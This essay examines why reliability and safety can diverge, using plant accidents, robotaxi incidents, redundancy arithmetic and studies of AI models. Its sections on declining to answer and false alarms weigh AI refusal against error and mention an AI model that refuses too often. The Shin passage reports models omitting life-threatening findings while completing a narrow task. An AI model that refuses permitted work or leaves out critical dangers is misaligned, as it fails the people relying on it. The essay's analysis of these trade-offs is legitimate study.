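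Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as one of four dimensions of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its results). A later review, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), also includes safety in its list of six. But Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide rare disasters. They score it separately by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, then subtracting the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a grave one has a severity of 1. Even this score can hide how severe an agent's violations are. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 percent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a grave violation in 1 percent.

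They define "safety" narrowly. An agent loses points for breaking listed rules, such as those requiring it to charge the right amount and check a customer's identity, but not for harms the list omits. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goals. Still, their results suggest that safety can change independently of the rest of reliability, since the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones but were hardly more consistent. The size of the difference is uncertain because the detailed safety results come from only the 26 airline tasks and a language model judged the violations.

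### The reactor and the chemical plant

Leveson claims that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. It is not necessary because people can arrange a system so that failures do no harm, as airlines do when they train pilots to cope with wrong weather forecasts. Her best-known example of why it is not sufficient is an accident at a chemical reactor in England, which she and Stephanopoulos take from the safety engineer Trevor Kletz.

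A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water through a condenser that carried heat away. The designers had programmed it to leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if it detected a fault anywhere in the plant. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the flow of water stayed low while the reaction heated up. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air.

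Leaving the controls alone is sensible when a process is running steadily, because an unnecessary change could upset it, but it is dangerous just after the catalyst goes in, when the cooling has to increase. Whoever wrote the rule had apparently not considered that a fault could occur then.

Leveson and Stephanopoulos say that no component failed and that more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. The low oil complicates this claim slightly, since it could be called a failure of the gearbox or its maintenance, and a better gearbox would have prevented the accident that day. But any other fault signal at the same moment would have had the same effect, and a more reliable computer would have followed the same rule. The plant needed a different rule, such as finishing the increase in cooling before leaving the controls alone.

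Reliability and safety can differ for a whole plant as well as for its parts. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that reliably meets its quota while releasing toxic material, sometimes continuously. She and Stephanopoulos distinguish a plant's mission, which is to make chemicals, from the constraints on how it may do so, such as not poisoning the neighbours. Reliability normally measures how consistently the plant achieves its mission, so a plant can be reliable while violating those constraints.

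A manager could add "no toxic releases" to the specification, and the plant would then count as unreliable whenever it leaked. This would help with the releases that somebody had thought of. But it would also combine idle time and toxic releases in one number, so a reliability of 99 percent could mean that the plant stood idle for three or four days in the year, or that it released gas for that long. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their average for much the same reason.

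### How far better components help

How much better components reduce losses depends on what share of the losses come from component failures. Suppose a hypothetical type of plant has 10 losses per million operating hours, 6 from component failures and 4 from interactions between components that are working properly. Making every component ten times as reliable cuts the 6 losses to 0.6 but leaves the other 4, for a total of 4.6. Even perfect components would leave those 4. If component failures had caused 9 of the 10 losses, the same tenfold improvement would have reduced the total to 1.9. If they had caused only 2, the total would have fallen only to 8.2.

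Real accidents are harder to classify. The 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery involved malfunctioning sensors, stuck valves and operators who had broken procedures, all of which look like component failures. Leveson and Stephanopoulos argue that these all stemmed from how the company's managers ran the site. An analyst who classified the explosion as a component failure would be right about the valves but would probably recommend buying better ones, which would then get the same poor maintenance.

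Leveson accepts that many losses still come from component failures, and presents her method as an extension of the older ones. She thinks accidents in which no component fails are becoming more common, mainly because computers let engineers build systems too complicated for anyone to foresee all the interactions. This seems plausible, but the share of accidents that happen this way will vary a lot between industries, and the arithmetic above shows how much that share matters.

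### AI models that do the task and leave out the danger

A model can also do exactly what somebody asked and leave out something more important. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether a narrow request makes models omit dangers that they would report if asked an open question. The experiment imitates a well-known study in which psychologists asked radiologists to search a chest scan for nodules, and 83 percent of the radiologists failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the psychologists had pasted into it.

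Shin wrote 64 short radiology cases by pairing each of eight descriptions of a lung nodule (a small growth that may be cancer) with each of eight dangerous findings, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with a life-threatening build-up of pressure). Shin gave each case to four models with three instructions: to report all clinically significant findings, to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, or to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. Shin later gave 24 of the cases to three larger models. Two language models judged whether each answer mentioned the dangerous finding.

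With the open instruction, the models mentioned it practically every time. The table shows how often they did so with the narrower ones.

| Model | Cases | "Detailed work-up of the nodule" | "Only the nodule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 64 | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 53% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | at most 9% | at most 9% |
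| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | at least 83% | at least 83% |

The GPT-5 figures are less certain than the rest because many of its answers were empty, leaving only 9 usable pairs of answers for the work-up instruction and 21 for the stricter one. Opus 4.8 was the clear exception. When Shin tried an even harsher instruction, which said that mentioning any other finding would count as failing the task, Opus 4.8 still reported the danger in 96 percent of cases. It was highly unreliable by that instruction's standard, though most patients would prefer a model that behaved this way.

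The original four models completed the nodule work-up in 91 percent of cases. But in about seven cases out of ten, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini completed the work-up and left out the life-threatening finding. A hospital that tested the models only on nodules would have rated them highly.

Something similar happened with images. Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the four original models to count the pairs of ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. But when asked to describe everything they saw, the models reported it in 79 to 96 percent of cases.

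The objection that the models were only following instructions is fair for the "only the nodule" instruction. The user had forbidden any mention of the danger, so those zeros are weak evidence of a problem. But the request for a detailed work-up forbade nothing, and a doctor who asked a colleague for one would certainly expect to hear about a collapsed lung. Shin replies that people also miss the gorilla because of an instruction, so following instructions is how the omission comes about. Whether or not the objection holds, the model met its specification and the patient was still in danger.

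The experiment has other limits. Shin generated the cases from templates, and every case contained a danger, which real scans seldom do. Both judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the models tested. Rescoring Haiku's answers without Haiku as a judge left the main results unchanged, but that check did not cover GPT-4o mini's answers. A small trial with real X-rays showed the same tendency, but the judges disagreed too often to give reliable figures. The experiment involved no patients, and in a hospital a radiologist might well also read the scan. Shin ran the tests in June 2026. The difference between Opus 4.8 and the other models suggests that training can largely remove the problem.

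A second check can also remove it. Shin gave GPT-4o mini's reports, together with the original cases, to another model and asked it to flag anything critical that the reports had left out. GPT-4o mini had reported none of the 24 dangerous findings, and the second model caught all of them. It also raised 3 false alerts on 24 matching cases without a danger, which could be a nuisance when dangers are rare. If 5 in every 1,000 nodule scans contained a second dangerous finding (another invented figure), the checker would raise about 125 false alerts to catch those 5. None of the three false alerts reported a made-up emergency, so each might take only a moment to dismiss, but busy doctors may start dismissing the real ones as well.

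### Accurate facial recognition and rushed repairs

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that policymakers make the old mistake of equating reliability with safety when they concentrate on the outputs of AI models. One of Dobbe's examples is facial recognition, which does more harm as it becomes more accurate if it is used to persecute a group of people. If a government were hunting 1,000 dissidents who walked past its cameras, a system that recognised 90 percent of them would find 900, and one that recognised 99 percent would find 990.

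This case differs from the reactor because the harm is intended. The people the system identifies suffer a loss, even though it is not an accident in the engineers' sense, and greater accuracy would not prevent it. Accuracy can also protect people, since a police force with a better system will arrest fewer innocent people by mistake. Whether a more accurate system is safer therefore depends on who uses it and what they do with a match.

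Useful tools can also cause trouble indirectly by making people hurry. AI tools now find security flaws in software quickly and cheaply, so organisations rush to install patches before attackers can exploit the flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly twenty times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). A security executive quoted in the article said organisations install emergency patches in core systems within hours, often without full testing, and the patches change components everything else depends on.

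In the clearest example, the US National Security Agency (NSA) patched its systems after AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. Some of the systems did not start up again properly. The patches caused three days of disruption to the internal network that staff use for classified messages, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). The AI tools had done their job and the flaws needed fixing. It is not clear whether the patches were faulty or clashed with something around them, so this may or may not have been an interaction accident, but it shows that repairing one component can disable the system it belongs to.

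Outages also hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration within the same week, but there is no evidence that they were linked. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies denied any connection and found no sign of a cyberattack. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI was not the cause. Some experts still suspect that hurried patching contributed to several of the outages.

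Patching more slowly would also be risky, because attackers can use a published flaw against anyone who has not fixed it. But a security researcher quoted by The Straits Times counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited only 1,363, or about 1.4 percent. An organisation that could predict which flaws attackers would exploit could test the other patches properly before installing them.

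### When reliability and safety rise together

People who run plants could agree with all this but find it rather academic, because reliable equipment usually makes a plant safer. Mostia, in *Process Automation Reliability vs. Safety*, a response to one of Leveson's talks, gives one reason they are often right. Maintenance departments use "reliability" to mean that pumps and vessels keep running, but safety departments use it to mean that emergency shutdown systems work when needed. Mostia thinks the two departments should work together more closely than they usually do.

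Making protective equipment more reliable makes a system safer. Suppose a reactor overheats once in ten years and its shutdown system fails one time in 100. The reactor will then overheat without being shut down about once in 1,000 years. If engineers improve the shutdown system so that it fails one time in 1,000, this will happen about once in 10,000 years. Similarly, if a car brakes when an AI model detects a pedestrian, a model that misses fewer pedestrians should reduce deaths, as long as drivers don't become less attentive.

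The reply also holds for machines that become dangerous as soon as they stop working, such as helicopter engines, and for simple equipment whose main hazard is breaking. According to Dobbe, Leveson herself says that reliability was a good proxy for safety when most accidents came from failing components. In these cases, engineers who know only that a system's parts have become more reliable can reasonably guess that the system has become safer.

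The guess is much weaker when the component's job is to produce something, such as chemicals or answers, because the consequences of its mistakes then depend on what happens to the output. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks is equally reliable whether or not a person reviews its work, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that it may be a useful assistant with that review and unacceptable if it acts alone.

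Even where reliability and safety have risen together, they may not continue to. In the invented plant with 10 losses per million hours, the first tenfold improvement in components prevented 5.4 of them. Interactions then caused 4 of the remaining 4.6, or 87 percent. A second tenfold improvement might cost as much as the first but would prevent only about 0.5 more. After years of seeing better parts make the plant safer, the engineers would have good reason to expect the next improvement to do the same.

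## When the less reliable system is the safer one

Engineers sometimes make a system safer by making it less reliable. A lift that stops whenever a door sensor gives an odd reading completes fewer trips than one that ignores such readings, but it is less likely to crush somebody. The benefit comes from replacing dangerous mistakes with harmless ones, even if the harmless ones happen more often. Unreliability alone does not make a system safer, since a smoke alarm with a flat battery protects nobody.

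Designers can also make a system less safe by accident when they make it more reliable. Leveson gives the example of a pressure tank. A stronger tank bursts less often, so it is more reliable, but the pressure is higher when it does burst and the damage may be worse. If a weak tank bursts once in 10 years and does £100,000 of damage, and a strong one bursts once in 30 years and does £1 million of damage, replacing the weak tank with the strong one raises the average loss from £10,000 a year to about £33,000.

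### Stopping in a safe state

In a fail-safe design, a failure leaves the system in a state that does no harm. On many trains, for example, air pressure in a long pipe holds the brakes off. If the pipe breaks, the pressure drops and the brakes come on, so the train arrives late but doesn't run away.

Suppose a city's driverless trains make a million trips a year and lose contact with the control centre on 2,000 of them. If a train that carries on without contact has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a collision, the city can expect one collision a year from these trips. If the trains that lose contact stop until it returns, these collisions do not happen, but 2,000 trains are late. The railway is safer, even though the share of trips that run normally falls from almost 100 percent to 99.8 percent.

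This assumes that stopping is harmless, which is seldom quite true. Passengers on a stranded train may force the doors open and walk along the track. If one stop in 10,000 led to a death that way, there would be one death every five years, and stopping would still be much safer than a collision every year. If one stop in 100 led to a death, there would be 20 deaths a year, and stopping would be safer only if a typical collision killed more than 20 people.

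Leveson points out that designers often have to choose whether a system should retreat to a safe state or continue its task at a higher risk of an accident. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because the most effective protections against an accidental explosion also make a bomb less likely to explode when its owners want it to.

### Two shutdown channels

Suppose a chemical plant has two shutdown channels, each consisting of a sensor and electronics that can stop the plant. Each channel misses 1 percent of demands, which are occasions when the plant needs to stop, and causes one false shutdown every ten years. The designers can let either channel stop the plant or require both to agree.

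If either channel can stop the plant, the plant fails to stop on a demand only when both miss it. If they fail independently, the probability of this is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. But each channel can also stop the plant needlessly, so false shutdowns roughly double. If both channels must agree, false shutdowns almost disappear, but the plant fails to stop when either channel misses the demand. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent. Many plants compromise by using three channels and stopping when any two agree.

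| Arrangement | Demands missed | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | One in 10 years |
| Two channels, either can stop the plant | 0.01% | One in 5 years |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1.99% | Very rare |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 0.03% | Very rare |

A manager who judged the two-channel designs by how steadily the plant ran would choose the one in which both channels must agree. But that design is about 200 times as likely as the other to fail when it is needed. If the plant overheats once in ten years, it will overheat without protection about once in 500 years under that design, compared with once in 100,000 years under the other.

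False shutdowns can also be dangerous, because starting up a plant is often riskier than running it. Compared with requiring both channels to agree, letting either one stop this plant prevents about 0.002 missed demands a year but causes about 0.2 extra restarts a year. If more than about one restart in 100 led to an accident as bad as a missed demand, requiring both channels to agree would be safer.

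The 0.01 percent figure also depends heavily on the channels failing independently. Suppose one in ten of each channel's misses has a cause that disables both channels, such as a technician setting both sensors wrongly on the same visit. Both channels then miss 0.1 percent of demands for this reason alone. Each channel's remaining misses, 0.9 percent of demands, coincide by chance on about 0.008 percent of demands. The total is roughly 0.108 percent, nearly eleven times the original figure. This is still far better than one channel, but a third channel adjusted by the same technician would hardly help, because it could reduce only the 0.008 percent.

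Bhopal's six safeguards and the missing seals on the L-1011's three engines were failures of this kind. Software makes the problem worse. Leveson writes that duplicating components, which worked well for electromechanical equipment, is ineffective against accidents that arise from software. Two copies of a faulty program will make the same mistake when they receive the same input. Two copies of an AI model may not always give identical answers, but they have learned the same things from the same data, so asking the model twice protects much less than asking two unrelated models.

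### Declining to answer

A system that answers questions can often avoid a mistake by declining to answer. Suppose two AI models receive the same 1,000 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 900 right and 100 wrong. Model B gets 700 right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 280. Model A gives 200 more correct answers but makes five times as many mistakes.

Whether A or B does less harm to its users depends on how much worse an error is than a refusal. If a refusal does 1 unit of harm and an error does c units, A's 100 errors do 100c units of harm, while B's 20 errors and 280 refusals do 20c + 280. These totals are equal when c = 3.5, so B does less harm if an error is more than 3.5 times as bad as a refusal. If a refusal means that somebody spends ten minutes looking up the answer, B is the better choice when an average error does more harm than 35 minutes of wasted work. That is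 easily the case for drug doses but probably not for film recommendations.

Somebody still has to handle the 280 questions that B declines. If a tired clerk answers them and gets 29 percent wrong, the clerk will add about 81 errors to B's 20, and the office will make slightly more errors than if it had used A. Declining therefore makes the whole system safer only when the person or machine that takes over gets less than about 29 percent of those questions wrong.

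Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often the models guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's test, which originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it did not get right, which includes those it answered only partially or not at all.

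The rates varied widely in autumn 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50 percent in late October, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 11 percent and Gemini 4 Argon had 4 percent. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate for OpenAI's models had fallen from 92 to 51 percent with GPT-6 Astra. The firm removed some questions in October because they had become too easy, so the September figure is not strictly comparable with later ones.

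A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate does not mean that a model knows much. The third-lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* standings, 8 percent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

A model with a high hallucination rate may still make few errors, because the rate leaves out the questions it gets right. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79 percent of answers right. Its net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it must have got about 12 percent wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9 percent. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57 percent. An imaginary model that gets only 40 percent right and has a hallucination rate of 4 percent would get 2.4 percent wrong and decline 57.6 percent. If a partial answer does as much harm as a refusal, the imaginary model does less harm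 overall once an error is more than about five times as harmful as a refusal.

The net score gives one point for a right answer, none for a refusal and minus one for a wrong answer. Relative to a right answer, an error therefore counts as twice as bad as a refusal. Model A scores 80 on this scale and model B scores 68, but a hospital for which an error is a hundred times worse than a refusal should not choose a model by its net score.

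This test measures factual knowledge, and wrong answers have no consequences. A model that declines to give a date when it is uncertain may still delete the wrong file. Engineers would need a different test to find out whether it also avoids risky actions when it is uncertain.

### A mediocre second checker

A component that makes many mistakes can still make a system safer if it catches some of another component's mistakes. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies this argument to AI in laboratories. It responds to LabSafety Bench, which tested current AI models and concluded that they were unsafe to use in laboratories because none identified more than 70 percent of hazards. Radpour objects that this treats the model as though it worked alone.

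Suppose a researcher misses 20 percent of hazards and an AI model misses 30 percent. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same hazard 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent of the time. Radpour also gives figures for a weaker model that misses 40 percent of hazards, which still reduces the joint misses to 8 percent. In another of Radpour's examples, a researcher on a night shift misses half of all hazards alone but 15 percent with the original model's help, which is better than the 20 percent the rested researcher misses alone.

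These are illustrations, not measurements, and they depend on the errors being independent. If the researcher misses a share h of the hazards and the model a share m, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

hm + ρ√(h(1 − h)m(1 − m))

With h = 0.2, m = 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss a hazard is 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183, or about 15 percent. The model then catches only about a quarter of the hazards the researcher misses, compared with more than two-thirds if their misses were uncorrelated. At a correlation of about 0.76, the highest possible with these figures, the model misses every hazard the researcher misses and so adds nothing.

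The researcher and the model could easily miss the same hazards. The researcher cannot see static electricity building up, and may also leave it out of the description they type into the computer. Radpour expects their errors to be mostly unrelated when the model only gives advice, because a model does not get tired or become used to bad habits. This is plausible for lapses of attention, but much less so for hazards that neither has information about.

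The researcher may also check less carefully once the model is there, an effect that experiments on human attention have examined. If the errors stay independent, the researcher's miss rate could rise from 20 percent to two-thirds before the benefit disappeared, since 0.3 × 0.667 = 0.2. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of errors, it could rise to only about 31 percent. Radpour recognises this danger and describes the worst case as people uncritically accepting wrong output from the model.

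A less reliable checker can be the better choice. If a second model misses only 10 percent of hazards, but the researcher misses those same hazards, the laboratory will overlook 10 percent of its hazards. It would overlook only 6 percent with the model that misses 30 percent independently of the researcher. A laboratory that chose between the two models by their benchmark accuracy would therefore buy the wrong one.

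There is some evidence that a second checker helps. Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent. Nearly all of this large improvement would have to come from cases where the AI was right and the doctor would have been wrong, so it does not show that a model could safely work alone.

LabSafety Bench raises particular concern about models that design experiments or run them without supervision, and Radpour's calculation does not fully address it. A checker that misses a hazard leaves the laboratory no worse off as long as the researcher stays attentive, but a model that designs an experiment can introduce a new hazard.

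### False alarms that people switch off

Radpour calls a false alarm "an operational friction" and a missed hazard "a systemic catastrophe". This is usually right for a single alarm, but people who get many false alarms may turn the alarm off.

Suppose one hazard detector catches 90 percent of leaks and gives 20 false alarms a week, while a less sensitive one catches 70 percent and gives one false alarm a month. If every laboratory leaves its detector on, the sensitive one is better. But if half the laboratories switch it off, it catches 45 percent of leaks across all of them. It would need to stay on in about 78 percent of laboratories to match the other detector. The designers cannot find out how many laboratories will leave it on by testing the detector, because that depends on how busy the staff are and whether their manager objects to switching it off.

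A plant manager tired of false shutdowns may tell somebody to bypass the more sensitive channel, and an office whose cautious AI model refuses too often may replace it with a bolder one. Anyone choosing a system that often stops, warns or declines should therefore estimate how long the people around it will put up with this.

### Operators who ignore the procedure

Human operators can also be unreliable in a useful way. Leveson writes that many operators have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that did not fit the situation. Operators have also caused accidents by following their training, as at Three Mile Island. She adds that managers tend to praise operators for departing from procedure when it turns out well and punish them when it turns out badly.

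Suppose a procedure is right in 990 emergencies out of 1,000 and leads to an accident in the other 10. Operators who always follow it will have 10 accidents. More independent operators might recognise 8 of the 10 bad cases and avoid those accidents. If they also wrongly ignore the procedure in 5 of the 990 good cases, causing an accident each time, they will have 7 accidents. If they do so in 15 good cases, they will have 17. So departing from the procedure helps only when operators can tell quite accurately which situations it does not fit, which depends on their training and on what their instruments show.

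Trained people can also make an unreliable machine acceptable. Dobbe gives the example of AI weather forecasting models, whose errors pilots can handle and new measurements can correct. The example shows only that an airline can be safe without highly reliable forecasts, provided its aircraft carry enough fuel to go around a storm or land elsewhere. This is a weaker claim than the others, because the bad forecasts do not make flying safer and better ones would still be welcome.

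### Systems with no safe state

Some systems have no harmless way to stop. An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait for instructions. A hospital pump delivering a painkiller can usually stop and sound an alarm, though the patient will be in pain until a nurse arrives. If the same pump is delivering a drug that maintains the patient's blood pressure, stopping could kill the patient within minutes. The manufacturer can't decide in advance how the pump should respond to a fault, because the safe response depends on which drug a nurse has loaded.

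Reliability matters much more when a system cannot reach a safe state immediately, and designers usually add backup equipment that lets such a system continue in a limited form. An airliner's safe state is on the ground, perhaps an hour away, so a twin-engined airliner is designed to reach an airport on one engine if the other fails.

### The robotaxi that pulled over

An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed that it can be hard to tell whether a state is safe. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian in a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped less than two seconds later.

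Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed what happened next from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. About a twentieth of a second after it stopped, the taxi started moving again to pull over. The woman was underneath, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

Pulling over was a safety measure meant to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman notes that the risk need not be minimal, despite the name. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump, because another vehicle could hit a car stopped in a traffic lane. But the taxi's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian, although one camera showed her lower legs throughout.

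The technical investigators identified no hardware or software failure, but the car had serious weaknesses. It did not recognise that the other car and the pedestrian were about to collide, and it could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. ISO 21448 covers inadequacies of this kind.

Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the collision, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a brief wait for their help would have been justified even though it blocked the road. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have chosen otherwise because critics had attacked the company over earlier robotaxis that stopped and obstructed traffic. If so, their response to that criticism made the car more dangerous after a collision. In this case, a car that stayed where it was would have been less reliable at clearing the road but much safer.

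A cruder safeguard ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the taxi's movement, one wheel spun, and the software responded to the wheel slip by gradually stopping the car. Otherwise the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. The software never detected that somebody was trapped, but it did not need to, because its rule was to stop whenever the car could not move normally. Pulling over safely, by contrast, required the software to locate the pedestrian.

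Cruise's earlier record could not have revealed the problem. According to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, this was the first time in more than five million miles of driving that a Cruise car had been involved in injuring a pedestrian. Those miles gave engineers plenty of evidence about how the cars behaved in ordinary traffic, but almost none about what a car would do with a person underneath it.

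### Robotaxis in a power cut

Even when it is safe for one car to stop, it may not be safe for hundreds to stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo's driverless taxis stopping in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

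Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it is making the safest choice. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up. Some cars waited a long time for an answer and added to the congestion.

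Asking for help is a form of abstention. It is sensible for a single car, but the trouble came from the number of cars asking. As an invented example, suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. On an ordinary day with 10 requests a minute, a car gets an answer almost immediately. If a power cut raises this to 60 requests a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After half an hour, 600 waiting cars are obstructing the city's streets, even though each one is working as its designers intended, and a car that joins the queue will wait 15 minutes.

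The power cut was a shared cause, like the technician who sets both sensors wrongly. An engineer who assumed that cars request help independently would have concluded that 600 simultaneous requests were practically impossible. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. It suggests that the resulting gridlock may be difficult to clear if a company treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

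The delays could matter more in a disaster. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of robotaxis could stall during an earthquake, flood or fire. These disasters often cut off electricity and mobile networks, so they could strand the cars when ambulances and fleeing residents most need the roads.

According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park during the power cut, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It later began updating the software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. This should help them cross more junctions without confirmation from a remote worker, but it also means relying more on the software's decisions. If those decisions are as good as they appear to have been in the 7,000 crossings, the change is probably worthwhile, although Waymo's figure does not show how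 many of those crossings a remote worker had approved.

### When the claim holds

The choice between carrying on and stopping can be written as a comparison. Let p be the probability that carrying on leads to a loss, and L the size of that loss. Let q be the probability that stopping leads to a loss, and S its size. Stopping is safer when pL is greater than qS. The same comparison applies to a model that declines a question or a plant that shuts down on one channel's signal. A less reliable system can therefore be the safer one when four conditions hold:

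- **The safe state is safe in the present circumstances.** Designers need to check this for each situation the system may be in, including the moments just after an accident. When the system can't tell which situation it is in, the best choice is usually the action that is least harmful if the guess is wrong. For the Cruise taxi, this meant staying still.
- **Somebody can take over the work that the system gives up.** The replacement must be accurate enough and available quickly enough, even on the worst day. Waymo could test this by simulating a city-wide power cut and measuring how long the cars wait.
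- **The backup makes different mistakes.** Multiplying two error rates does not establish this. Radpour recommends that benchmarks measure how often a person and a model detect hazards together and how strongly their errors are correlated. A laboratory could do this by giving both of them the same 1,000 hazards and counting how many neither finds. If the count is near 60, the errors are nearly independent, and if it is near 150, most of the expected benefit is missing.
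- **People leave the safeguard switched on.** This is easiest when false alarms are rare or take only a few seconds to deal with. A company can find out by recording how often its staff bypass an alarm, and it should start counting before an accident gives it a reason to.

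## How a more accurate machine can make people less watchful

Radpour's laboratory calculation multiplied a researcher's miss rate by an AI model's, which works only if the researcher keeps checking as carefully as before. People often check a machine less once they expect it to be right, which psychologists call automation complacency. If their checking declines enough, a more accurate machine can make the whole system less safe.

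### From rare errors to slow recovery

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how this happens in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. She noticed that designers who consider operators unreliable try to automate their jobs, but leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Usually these are watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong. Automation makes people worse at both tasks, in four steps.

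As a machine becomes more accurate, its errors become rare. Someone who reviews 100 answers a day will see, on average, five mistakes a day if the machine is wrong 5 percent of the time, but only one every ten working days if it is wrong 0.1 percent of the time.

People check a machine less as it becomes more accurate. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

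Operators also lose practice. A skilled operator brings a process to a new level with few adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct. Operators' knowledge of the plant fades in the same way. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

Finally, operators recover slowly when they have to take over. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly has had no such preparation. The automatic controls may also have hidden a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer could. And because the problem is usually an unusual one, the operator needs more skill than normal, but lack of practice has left them with less.

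Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training their operators. Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's experiments and does not estimate the size of the overall effect.

### When better accuracy lets more errors through

An invented example shows how large the effect would have to be. If a machine gets a share e of its answers wrong and people catch a share c of those errors, the share of answers that are wrong and get through is

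e(1 − c)

Suppose an AI model is wrong 5 percent of the time and people catch 80 percent of its errors. Then 1 percent of its answers are uncaught errors. Now suppose a more accurate model is wrong only 2 percent of the time, but people trust it more and catch only 30 percent of its errors. Then 1.4 percent of its answers are uncaught errors.

People would have to catch half of the better model's errors to do as well as before. A model that was wrong less than 1 percent of the time would do better than the original arrangement even if nobody checked it. So the danger in this example is greatest when a model is accurate enough that people stop checking it but still wrong often enough to need checking.

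The formula leaves out the errors that checkers can introduce. If people also overrule 1 percent of the first model's correct answers, the final error rate rises from 1 percent to 1.95 percent. The formula also counts all errors equally, although the few that remain in a very accurate model may be unusually serious or hard to spot.

### Attention in a flight simulator

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported what they described as the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for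 others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than those with the changing one. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people did it very well, however reliable the routine was.

The study compared constant with varying reliability, so it shows that people check a machine less when it is predictable, not necessarily when it is accurate. It also suggests that complacency is partly a way of dividing attention. Someone with three tasks neglects the one that seems to need the least attention, and a nurse with a full ward and an AI monitoring system might do the same. The half-hour sessions were too short to show how months of monitoring affect someone who has no other task, such as the safety driver in a self-driving test car.

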